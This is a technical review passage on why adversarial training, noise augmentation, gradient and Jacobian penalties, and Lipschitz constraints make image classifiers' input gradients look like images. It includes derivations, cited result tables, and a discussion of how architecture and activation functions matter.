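The guarantee applies to any base network, but a standard one misclassifies most of the noisy copies, so the average is usually wrong or too close to a tie to certify anything. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed standard network classified about 10% of clean images correctly, the rate expected from guessing. Salman and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.25$ in their main experiments, somewhat more noise than SmoothGrad normally needs, so a standard network may do better at SmoothGrad's settings. But a clear SmoothGrad picture is not evidence that the network is robust, or even that the averaged network classifies well.

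### A denoiser in front of a standard classifier

The denoiser in the table is a separate network, $D$, that removes the added noise before the image reaches the standard classifier. The smoothed classifier averages $f(D(x+\varepsilon))$, and the guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together. *Denoised Smoothing* trained a denoiser for each noise level. Later versions use a diffusion model and, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), moved to single-step denoising because errors accumulate over many steps.

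This is a promising test case for gradient alignment, since the classifier's weights never change. By the chain rule, the gradient of a class score is now

$$\nabla_x f_c(D(x)) = J_D(x)^\top\, \nabla f_c(D(x)),$$

where $J_D$ is the denoiser's Jacobian and the gradient on the right is the classifier's own, taken at the denoised image. For the denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error, $J_D(x)$ equals $1/\sigma^2$ times the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $x$. That covariance is close to zero in directions in which realistic images do not vary, so the denoiser should remove much of the static from the classifier's gradient. Any alignment would then come largely from the denoiser's knowledge of images.

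Salman and colleagues' main experiments measured certified accuracy and did not examine gradients. One result suggests that certified accuracy could improve without gradients becoming better aligned. Training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's labels, as well as to reconstruct the image, raised certified accuracy but left strange artefacts in the denoised images.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses a classifier to steer an image generator, and finds that the classifier's gradients work better when taken on denoised images than on noisy ones. But the generator itself keeps the images realistic, so their quality is not evidence that the classifier's gradients are aligned.

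### Why small noise acts like a gradient penalty

The link between noise and gradients is easiest to see in a linear model with a squared-error loss. Since the noise has mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot (x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|^2.$$

Training with noise is the same as penalizing the squared length of the weight vector, which is the model's input gradient. Srinivas and colleagues trace this result to Bishop (1995).

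For a neural network the relation is only approximate. If the noise is small and the loss is smooth, expanding the loss to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\varepsilon)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr} \nabla_x^2 L(x).$$

The first-order term vanishes because positive and negative noise cancel, so what remains is a penalty on the curvature of the loss. To connect it to the gradient, take the cross-entropy loss and suppose that the network's probabilities $p_i$ are correct, so that an image like $x$ has label $i$ with probability $p_i$. The average of the curvature term over the labels is

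$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i p_i \Big(\|\nabla_x \log p_i\|^2 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2 p_i}{p_i}\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i p_i \|\nabla_x \log p_i\|^2.$$

The second derivatives cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves $\sigma^2/2$ times the average squared length of the loss gradient.

With two classes, the sum equals $p_1 p_2 \|\nabla_x z_1 - \nabla_x z_2\|^2$. As in adversarial training, a pattern that the class gradients share adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes certain. With the same gradients, it is about 25 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5.

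The expansion also shows why noise augmentation needs such large perturbations. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically changes the loss by about $\sigma\|g\|$, where $g$ is the loss gradient, because most of the noise is at right angles to $g$. An L2 attacker can cause the same change with a perturbation of length $\sigma$. By this measure, the ImageNet noise of length 194 is comparable to an attack of length 0.5. But the approximation assumes small noise, and $\sigma = 0.5$ is half the pixel range, so the comparison is only weak evidence about what happened in Kaur and colleagues' network.

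### Pang and colleagues' theorem

A gradient penalty explains why noise training shrinks gradients but does not explain why they would come to resemble anything. Pang and colleagues offer a theorem that connects them to the data. Let $v = \sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise, $p_v(x \mid y)$ the density of noisy images in class $y$, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the network's probability, and $R(v)$ the average cross-entropy loss on noisy images. With the network's weights fixed,

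$$\frac{dR}{dv} = \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_x \log p_v(x \mid y)\big].$$

The second factor is the score of the class. The proof takes two steps:

1. Adding Gaussian noise spreads a density out like heat, so $p_v$ changes with $v$ at a rate of half the sum of its second derivatives.
2. Integration by parts moves one of those derivatives onto $\log p_\theta$. This step assumes that the boundary terms vanish, meaning that the density falls away fast enough far from the data.

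For small noise, $R(v)$ is approximately the clean loss plus $v$ times this derivative at $v = 0$. This approximation also requires the clean images to have a smooth density, which is doubtful if they lie on a thin surface in pixel space. Pang and colleagues conclude that noise training encourages alignment between the network's gradient and the data's gradient.

The sign of the product is a problem for this explanation. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a negative product, in which $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ points against the score, as Pang and colleagues state. A large-perturbation image is made by following $\nabla_x \log p_\theta$ for the target class. If this gradient pointed against the score, the search would move away from realistic images of that class, but Kaur and colleagues saw it move towards them.

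The derivation in the previous section suggests reading Pang and colleagues' term as the curvature penalty averaged over the data, rewritten by integration by parts. If the network's probabilities are correct, the term equals half the average squared length of $\nabla_x \log p_\theta$. In that case the gradient already agrees with the score on average, and training can reduce the term by making the gradient shorter. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it does not show that noise training turns gradients towards the score.

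Pang and colleagues also show that the match cannot be perfect. The network's probabilities add up to 1 for every image, so their gradients add up to zero. The gradients of the class densities, weighted by how common the classes are, instead add up to the gradient of the overall image density, which is generally not zero.

### What an ideal noise-trained classifier would show

A more direct argument starts from the ideal classifier for noisy images, whose gradient is again the class score minus the weighted average of all the class scores. Let $D_i(x)$ be the best reconstruction of the clean image, in mean squared error, given the noisy image $x$ and the information that it belongs to class $i$. Each class score is then $(D_i(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, and the noisy image cancels:

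$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(D_y(x) - \sum_i p_\sigma(i \mid x)\, D_i(x)\Big).$$

The gradient is the difference between two reconstructions, one that assumes class $y$ and one averaged over all classes. For a cat, it would show how to make the image look more like a cat and less like the alternatives. It has the right sign for making large-perturbation images, and it requires neither an attack nor averaging at prediction time. A real network only approximates this gradient, and two classifiers with similar probabilities can still have different gradients.

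The argument also suggests why noise training and averaging worked best together for Smilkov and colleagues. Training with $\sigma = 0.5$ uses only very noisy images, so a clean photograph is unlike anything the network was trained on. Averaging computes the gradients on noisy copies of the photograph, where the network has learned to approximate the ideal classifier.

Srinivas and colleagues compared every network with a score computed at one fixed noise level, although the ideal gradient changes with the noise used in training. Their measurements rose and then fell as the training noise increased, and this mismatch may account for some of the decline at high noise. It is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the networks' accuracy also fell and their gradients stopped looking like the objects.

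## Do gradient, Jacobian and Lipschitz penalties produce them without adversarial examples?

Penalising the size of a network's gradients can make them look aligned even when the network trains only on clean images. In the best example, a network trained this way on ImageNet has gradients that look much like those of an adversarially trained network. The evidence for the generative effect is weaker. Limiting a gradient's size also does not by itself determine its direction.

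### Training with a gradient penalty

Noise augmentation penalises the gradient only indirectly. A gradient penalty does so explicitly, as in the version that Ross and Doshi-Velez used:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2 \Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
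2. Differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels to get the input gradient $g$, keeping a record of the operations involved.
3. Add up the squares of the entries of $g$, multiply by $\lambda$, and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate this total with respect to the weights, and update them.

Step 4 differentiates a derivative, so Drucker and LeCun called the method double backpropagation. The derivative of the penalty is $2\lambda (\partial g / \partial \theta)^\top g$. The matrix $\partial g / \partial \theta$ has a row for every pixel value and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store, but software can compute the product directly. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, each training step took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty as in standard training, and closer to three times as long in adversarial training with one-step attacks.

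### Loss gradients, Jacobians and Lipschitz constants

A penalty on the loss gradient does not penalize patterns that all the class gradients share, because these cancel in the loss gradient. A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. With two classes, of which class 1 is correct, the loss gradient has length $p_2 \|\nabla_x z_1 - \nabla_x z_2\|$. If the correct logit is 2 higher than the other, $p_2$ is 0.119. Doubling both logits doubles the class gradients, but it also raises the difference between the logits to 4, which lowers $p_2$ to 0.018. The loss gradient becomes 70% shorter, although its direction and the decision boundary stay the same. On a misclassified image, doubling the logits makes the loss gradient longer, which limits how far a network can reduce the penalty this way.

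A Jacobian penalty adds up the squared lengths of all the class gradients:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_c \|\nabla_x z_c\|_2^2.$$

This is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, here taken for the logits. Doubling every logit quadruples it, and shared patterns add to it. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use a cheaper estimate. They draw a random vector $u$ with one independent entry per class, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and differentiate the single number $u \cdot z$. The products of different entries of $u$ average out to zero, so

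$$\mathbb{E}_u \|\nabla_x (u \cdot z)\|_2^2 = \|J\|_F^2.$$

The loss-gradient and Jacobian penalties act only at the training images, whereas a limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to every input. If a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, then $|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\|x - x'\|_2$ for any two images $x$ and $x'$. In a chain of layers, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so such a network with ReLU units is 1-Lipschitz if no weight matrix increases the length of any vector.

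### Early experiments

The evidence that Ross and Doshi-Velez offer for readable gradients consists of pictures, and they make no quantitative claim about them. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The derivative they displayed is neither the usual loss gradient nor a class gradient. It is the gradient of the cross-entropy between equal probabilities for all $C$ classes and the network's prediction:

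$$\nabla_x \Big( -\frac{1}{C} \sum_i \log p_i \Big) = \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i - \frac{1}{C} \sum_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is nearly certain of one class, this is the gradient of that class minus the average of all the class gradients. It shows which changes would make the network more certain, and unlike the loss gradient, it doesn't fade as confidence grows. Patterns shared by all the class gradients cancel here too, so a clean picture does not rule out shared noise. On house numbers, as the penalty strength varied, the pictures tended to be more readable when accuracy under FGSM was higher.

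Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed 11 people attacked images, each of which had fooled its network into predicting a target digit. The MNIST images came from an attack that changes one or two pixels at a time, and the house numbers from a repeated, targeted version of FGSM. People chose the target digit as the most plausible label for the penalised network's MNIST images 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the standard network's. For the house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%.

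The study also reports how often the network's mistake was "reasonable": 41.8% against 26.0% on MNIST, and 81.5% against 63.3% on house numbers. This measure is less convincing, because it counts a mistake as reasonable if a person could not recognise any digit in the image. The differences were also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study included no adversarially trained network, so it cannot show which kind of training produces more meaningful changes.

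*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) penalises the Frobenius norm of the whole Jacobian. The penalty greatly reduced the norm and made networks more robust to random and adversarial perturbations, while retaining test accuracy. These results do not establish whether the gradients are perceptually aligned.

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) introduces JARN, which instead trains the Jacobian to resemble an image. The paper reports greater robustness than standard training on three image data sets, and competitive results when JARN is combined with FGSM training. Because JARN trains for this resemblance directly, it tests whether image-like gradients lead to robustness, not whether a penalty on gradient size alone would produce them.

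Etmann and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that question. In the measurements described earlier, both groups found that alignment improved with the gradient penalty, at least up to a point.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied a loss-gradient penalty to Swin-B on ImageNet. Their training loss was

$$0.8\, L + 1.2\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

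with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$. The network receives pixel values divided by $\sigma$, so $\epsilon/\sigma$ is the budget in the network's own units. If both weights were 1, this would be the dual-norm estimate of the worst loss in an L-infinity ball of radius 4/255, so the penalty stands in for the attack.

The penalised and adversarially trained networks in the table both began as a standard pre-trained Swin-B. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last column gives the average L2 norm of the loss gradient.

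| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 0.31 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 0.31 |

The penalty reduced the gradient's average L2 norm to the same value as adversarial training did. Each penalised training step took 63% as long as an adversarial one. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

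The gradients of the penalised and adversarially trained networks look similar, as their equal edge correlations would suggest, and both resemble the photograph. The penalised network saw only clean images in this training, so alignment in this narrow sense requires neither an attack nor distorted images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also displayed perturbations from a ten-step attack with a budget of 4/255, which still resembled the photograph, though less clearly. They did not follow the gradient far enough towards a target class to test the generative effect.

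Gradient masking is a concern because training directly penalises large loss gradients, but several checks make it unlikely. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients and others that target a different loss. Doubling the number of iterations in most of its attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also attacked the penalised network with images made using the adversarially trained one. The penalised network classified 63.6% of these images correctly, compared with 54% when the same attack used its own gradients. If its own gradients were misleading, the images made with the other network should have fooled it more often.

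The two robust networks differ more away from the clean images. Along the path from a photograph to its adversarial example, the gradient's size and the curvature of the loss grew faster in the penalised network. This would explain why the gap in robust accuracy widens from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. It is also a reason to expect the penalised network to produce worse images under large perturbations, since making those images requires gradients far from any training image.

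The two networks' gradients also differed in ways that are harder to see in a picture. On misclassified photographs, the adversarially trained network's gradients were mostly large, while the penalised network's were often small. The adversarially trained network also had more gradient entries very close to zero, almost all in the green channel. Penalising green-channel gradients more heavily did not reproduce the adversarially trained network's advantage.

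Training with the penalty worked poorly with ReLU units, and could also collapse with a high initial learning rate or an optimiser that did not adapt its step size for each weight. The penalty comes close to adversarial training in robustness on CIFAR-10 as well as on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty had 77.7% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% after adversarial training.

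### Smoothness and the decision boundary

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, argue that adversarial training contains a hidden Lipschitz penalty. By the dual-norm approximation, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the loss gradient. The ordinary loss places the decision boundary between the classes, which they call "orienting" it, and the penalty smooths the network's output near the training images. They claim that orientation and smoothness together are sufficient for recognisable large-perturbation images, but that smoothness alone is not.

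They extend the argument to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises the loss on clean images plus $\beta$ times the largest change in the predicted probabilities within the ball. If the change is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, then for a small perturbation $\delta$ it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top J^\top F J\, \delta.$$

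Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the probabilities, and $F$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/p_i$. TRADES therefore penalises changes in all class probabilities, with more weight on improbable classes, whereas ordinary adversarial training penalises the gradient of a single loss.

Helland and VanHoudnos prove that keeping $F^{1/2}J$ small throughout a region limits the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities there. Their claim that the same limit holds for the logits is false. If every logit is the same function $h(x)$, the probabilities are constant and $J$ is zero, however sharply $h$ varies. A network with smooth probabilities can therefore still have noisy class gradients. The proof also needs a bound over a whole region, while the penalty acts at individual training images.

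To test their claim, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from the same initial weights. They then took 2,048 gradient steps from random noise towards each class, with no limit on the distance.

| Training | Appearance of the images, as judged by Helland and VanHoudnos |
|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Defensive distillation | Some patterns, but seldom enough to identify the class |
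| Loss-gradient penalty | Recognisable parts, such as tyres, antlers and a bird's head |
| Weighted Jacobian penalty | Scattered versions of these parts |
| FGSM or PGD training | Recognisable, in a few cases strikingly so |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | Less recognisable than with FGSM or PGD training |
| TRADES, $\beta = 10{,}000$ | No recognisable classes |

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first one. It made the output smoother but gave no real robustness.

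The two explicit penalties produced some of the generative effect without adversarial examples, but clearly less than FGSM or PGD training did. Both penalised networks had lower clean accuracy than the others and were less robust than the adversarially trained ones, so we cannot tell whether the effect was weaker because the attack was left out or because the classifiers were worse. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ was the most robust but did not give the most recognisable images, so more smoothness does not always help.

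The evidence that both smoothness and orientation are needed is weaker than it may appear from the table. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, the network labelled every image a ship, so this case shows only that a classifier that ignores its input has no useful gradients. Helland and VanHoudnos also use the idea of orientation inconsistently. They first describe standard training as purely orienting the boundary, but later call the standard network neither smooth nor oriented. They expected distillation to fail because it does not orient the boundary "adversarially", but when it partly succeeded, they attributed this to orientation inherited from the first network. Without a separate measure of orientation, almost any result would fit their explanation.

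The Swin-B experiment supports a limited form of the claim, because ordinary classification loss plus an explicit penalty gave clean displayed gradients. The rise and fall that Srinivas and colleagues measured also fits, since too large a penalty makes the network less sensitive to differences between classes. But Gong and colleagues found that adding the gradient norm to the loss did not produce structured gradients on ImageNette, so a penalty in the training loss does not guarantee aligned gradients. Their training may have run into the difficulties that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe, though no experiment has tested this.

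Recognisable images can also contain more than the object. Helland and VanHoudnos report that pictures generated for the horse class often included a rider, and roughly 20% of the horse photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set have one.

### Why a shorter gradient can look like an image

A penalty on a gradient's length can also change its direction, because some parts of the gradient contribute nothing to classification. Suppose a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$ must satisfy $y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every training image $x_i$. Any component of $w$ orthogonal to all the training images makes $w$ longer without changing the output on any of them. The shortest $w$ that satisfies the constraint therefore has no such component and is a weighted sum of training images. Ordinary training does nothing to remove such a component, because the loss does not depend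 on it.

Walker and colleagues prove a similar result for networks, one training image at a time. Near an image $x$, a ReLU network is a linear function $Jx + b$. They fix an upper limit on $\|J\|_F^2 + \|b\|_2^2$ and ask which Jacobian gives the lowest loss. If the loss is convex, and if the network can change its loss on each training image independently of the others, every row of the best $J$ is a multiple of $x$. With cross-entropy and $C$ classes, the class gradients are

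$$\nabla_x z_y = \gamma \sqrt{C-1}\; x, \qquad \nabla_x z_c = -\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{C-1}}\; x \quad \text{for } c \ne y,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that depends on the image.

The theorem gives a mathematical reason for image-like gradients, but it does not explain the generative effect. On a photograph of a dog, the gradient for "cat" would be a negative of the same photograph, so a small step along it would fade the dog without drawing a cat. The correct class's gradient would also show the whole photograph, including irrelevant background. The theorem describes alignment in the sense of Etmann and colleagues, which does not require the gradient to single out the features a person would use.

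Its main assumption, that a network can change its loss on each training image independently, is also doubtful for large image collections, because a network that treats similar images alike cannot do this. Walker and colleagues call data for which the assumption holds "sparse", and they expect alignment to weaken as the training images cover the input space more densely. In a fully connected network trained on 2,000 MNIST digits, alignment fell as they applied stronger shifts, rotations and noise to the training images. They measured alignment as the absolute cosine between an image and the direction in which the network's outputs change most, and did not ask people to judge the gradients.

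The GrokAlign Jacobian penalty worked better on MNIST than a penalty aimed specifically at the part of the Jacobian at right angles to the image, and a single random vector per estimate was enough. In a related MNIST experiment, however, very strong penalties drove the Jacobian to zero and accuracy fell sharply. These results add quantitative evidence that a Jacobian penalty can align gradients with images, but they cover only small networks and this one kind of alignment.

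### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole network can guarantee that small perturbations won't change a prediction, which penalties at training images cannot do. If the sign of a 1-Lipschitz function $f$ determines which of two classes is predicted, no perturbation of $x$ with an L2 norm below $|f(x)|$ can change the prediction. Helland and VanHoudnos report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) observed recognisable gradients in classifiers with constrained Lipschitz constants.

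A Lipschitz constraint alone cannot explain perceptually aligned gradients. Dividing a network's output by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz but leaves every prediction unchanged. This shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so it looks just as noisy once rescaled for display. The constraint can affect the direction only if training also encourages a wide margin between classes.

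Optimal-transport training provides such a reward. In its basic form, it looks for the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest difference between its average values on the two classes:

$$\max_{f \text{ is 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{class 1}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{class 2}}[f(x')].$$

The maximum equals the average distance that images of one class must move to turn into images of the other, if one pairs them up as economically as possible. For an image $x$ and its partner $x'$, the best function satisfies $f(x) - f(x') = \|x - x'\|_2$. A 1-Lipschitz function can reach this difference only by rising at its maximum rate all the way from $x'$ to $x$. Wherever the gradient exists on that line, it must therefore be

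$$\nabla_x f = \frac{x - x'}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

The gradient shows the difference between $x$ and $x'$, two images from opposite classes, so moving against it leads straight from $x$ to $x'$. In the ideal case, this would produce a gradient that looks structured when displayed, as well as the generative effect, without any adversarial examples.

How the gradient looks to a person depends on which images are paired. Optimal transport compares pixels, so it may match a dog with a cat because their backgrounds have similar colours, even if the animals are in different places. The gradient would then show two overlapping animals, one as a photographic negative. A real network also only approximates the best function. Even a large difference in average values between the two classes does not ensure that every image falls on the correct side of the decision boundary.

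## Do architecture, data set and image size matter?

Adversarial training produces perceptually aligned gradients in convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks that label every pixel of an image. Architecture still matters, because some designs leave grid patterns in the gradient and one common component can make a gradient penalty fail. Researchers have run controlled tests of how activation functions, pooling layers and the amount of training data affect robustness. No one seems to have run a controlled test of how architecture, number of classes, image size or amount of data affects alignment.

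### Activation functions

Each unit in a network passes its input through a nonlinear function called the activation function. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar in shape to ReLU, which has a kink at zero. GELU multiplies its input $u$ by $\Phi(u)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether ReLU's kink interferes with a gradient penalty. They replaced the ReLU units of a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which reduced its clean accuracy to 0%. They then restored the network with three passes through the training data, and gave the ReLU network the same three passes. Next, they trained copies of each network for 50 passes with either the penalty or three-step PGD. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

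| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points under the penalty and by only 1 point under adversarial training.

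A single unit shows why. Let $f(x) = a\,\sigma(wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The input gradient is $a w\, \sigma'(wx+b)$, and to reduce it, training needs its derivatives with respect to the weights:

$$\frac{\partial f'}{\partial b} = a w\, \sigma''(wx+b), \qquad \frac{\partial f'}{\partial w} = a\, \sigma'(wx+b) + a w x\, \sigma''(wx+b).$$

For ReLU, $\sigma'$ is either 0 or 1, so $\sigma''$ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The penalty therefore has no effect on $b$ during training, even though a large enough change in $b$ would switch the unit off and remove the gradient altogether. For GELU, $\sigma''$ is about 0.8 at zero and changes smoothly, so the penalty can affect $b$.

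The penalty still gives a deep ReLU network some training signal, through terms like $a\,\sigma'$ and the curvature of the softmax. But the network's input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the computed derivative ignores those jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it only needs first derivatives of the loss, taken at the perturbed image.

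A gradient penalty can work with ReLU in some settings. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s, which normally use ReLU, with a penalty on CIFAR-10, and the networks' gradients became more similar to the score. The ResNet-50 test used only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might also have worked there. A smooth activation function is not enough on its own. Gong and colleagues added the gradient norm to the loss for EfficientNets, which normally use the smooth function SiLU, and got no structured gradients.

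The ResNet-50 comparison is evidence about robustness. In the paper's pictures, the loss gradients of robust networks with different architectures also resemble the photograph and each other. A conference poster by Rodriguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, *Characterising Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, shows gradients for the ReLU and GELU networks under both kinds of training. But the penalised ReLU network can hardly classify images, so a noisy gradient from it could result from failed training rather than from ReLU directly. The adversarially trained pair would be a fairer test of alignment because their accuracies nearly match. The paper gives edge correlations only for Swin-B networks.

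### Convolutional networks and transformers

Adversarial training has a similar effect on the size of the loss gradient in convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens using a mechanism called attention. The table gives results from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues for publicly available ImageNet networks. The last column is the average sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries.

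| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Standard | 76.4% | 0.0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | Standard | 84.8% | 0.0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | Adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | Standard | 86.1% | 0.0% | 2,408 |
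| Swin-L (transformer) | Adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

The gradient became 53 times smaller in ResNet-50, 104 times in Swin-B and 71 times in Swin-L. Different research groups trained the robust ResNet and Swin networks, so we can't conclude from these ratios that transformers benefit more.

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers more designs. It compares 38 models, including image classifiers, models that match images with text, and models that give written answers to questions about images. For each model, it reduces an image and its loss gradient to edge maps and measures how well the two maps match. For the question-answering models, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the words in an answer.

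Wang and colleagues ranked the models by this match and by robust accuracy. On images unrelated to the models' tasks, the two rankings agreed on 83.7% of pairs of models, compared with 50% for a random order. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries reduced agreement substantially, so the entries' layout matters as well as their sizes.

The link between robustness and edge-like gradients therefore extends well beyond convolutional classifiers. But we can't tell from the ranking which architecture has the best-aligned gradients. Wang and colleagues compare models only within groups that share a task and an attack, and the models in a group can differ in architecture, training method and training budget. The question-answering group has only five models, so it gives only ten pairs to compare.

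The generative effect also occurs in models without a fixed list of classes. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes CLIPAG, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Following the gradient of that score can generate an image from a written description. The method needs gradients taken on altered views of the image (augmentation). According to the paper, this suggests that gradients from a single view carry too little information to produce realistic images.

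Two studies compare the architectures with human judgements, though neither uses gradients. Of the four robust ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues tested most closely, the two convolutional ones, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, showed a weak positive match with people once the analysis took confidence into account. The most similar pair is ConvNeXt-L and the transformer Swin-L, which both have about 197 million weights and were trained against the same L-infinity budget with similar 300-epoch schedules. Their robust accuracies were 60.1% and 62.3%. This weakly favours convolution, but the evidence comes from one pair of networks and concerns category boundaries.

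*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses the activations of robust CLIP models to judge how similar two images look. On NIGHTS, a data set of human similarity judgements, a convolutional model did better than two transformers of similar size, both on clean images and under attack. On BAPPS, another such data set, it matched them on clean images but was slightly less robust. Larger transformers did worse than smaller ones, but a different group trained the larger models.

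### Patches, strides and pooling

Both architectures can add patterns to the gradient that have nothing to do with the object. In a vision transformer, the pattern comes from the patches. Let $x_p$ be the pixel values of a patch and $E$ the matrix that turns them into a token $e_p$. By the chain rule, the class gradient within the patch is

$$\nabla_{x_p} z_c = E^\top \nabla_{e_p} z_c.$$

The gradient in each patch is therefore a mixture of the same learned patterns, the rows of $E$, and it need not continue smoothly into the next patch.

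*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares a vision transformer with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 under the same training protocol. The transformer's maps had a grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches, even after averaging over 20 noisy copies. These maps describe the influence between a training image and a test image, so they are not ordinary class gradients, but the calculation passes through the same matrix.

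The paper goes too far in attributing the grid to gradients being independent in each patch and concluding that patch size limits the detail. Attention links the gradients of different tokens. A 16×16 colour patch has 768 values, as many as a token in the common ViT-B design, so the matrix that maps patches to tokens can pass on any pattern within a patch.

Swin transformers restrict attention to local windows, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) notes a fine texture aligned with these windows in their gradient-based maps, seen by eye but not measured. The much coarser blocks in class activation maps appear because the method enlarges the last layer's 7 by 7 grid 32 times to cover the image. Two transformers without shifted windows show the same blocks, so the blocks are not evidence of a blocky input gradient.

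Convolutional networks have their own grid patterns in the gradient, which come from filters that move more than one position at a time. Suppose a filter three positions wide moves two positions per step. Neighbouring placements overlap by one position, so every second position in a row receives a gradient from two placements and the others from one. If all the weights and incoming gradients equal 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the pattern is a repeating block with the values 1, 2, 2 and 4.

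A filter one position wide with the same step size is a more extreme case. It skips three of every four positions in a two-dimensional layer, so those positions receive no gradient through it. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain such filters, which add noise to images reconstructed by gradient descent. If another branch of the network uses wider filters, the skipped positions can still receive a gradient through that branch, which gives an uneven grid instead of empty spots.

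*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tests three ways of reducing these patterns in ImageNet networks. All three lowered the gradient's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, at every layer. But a method that changes only the gradient calculation does not change the classifier, so the smoother picture it produces is not the classifier's true gradient.

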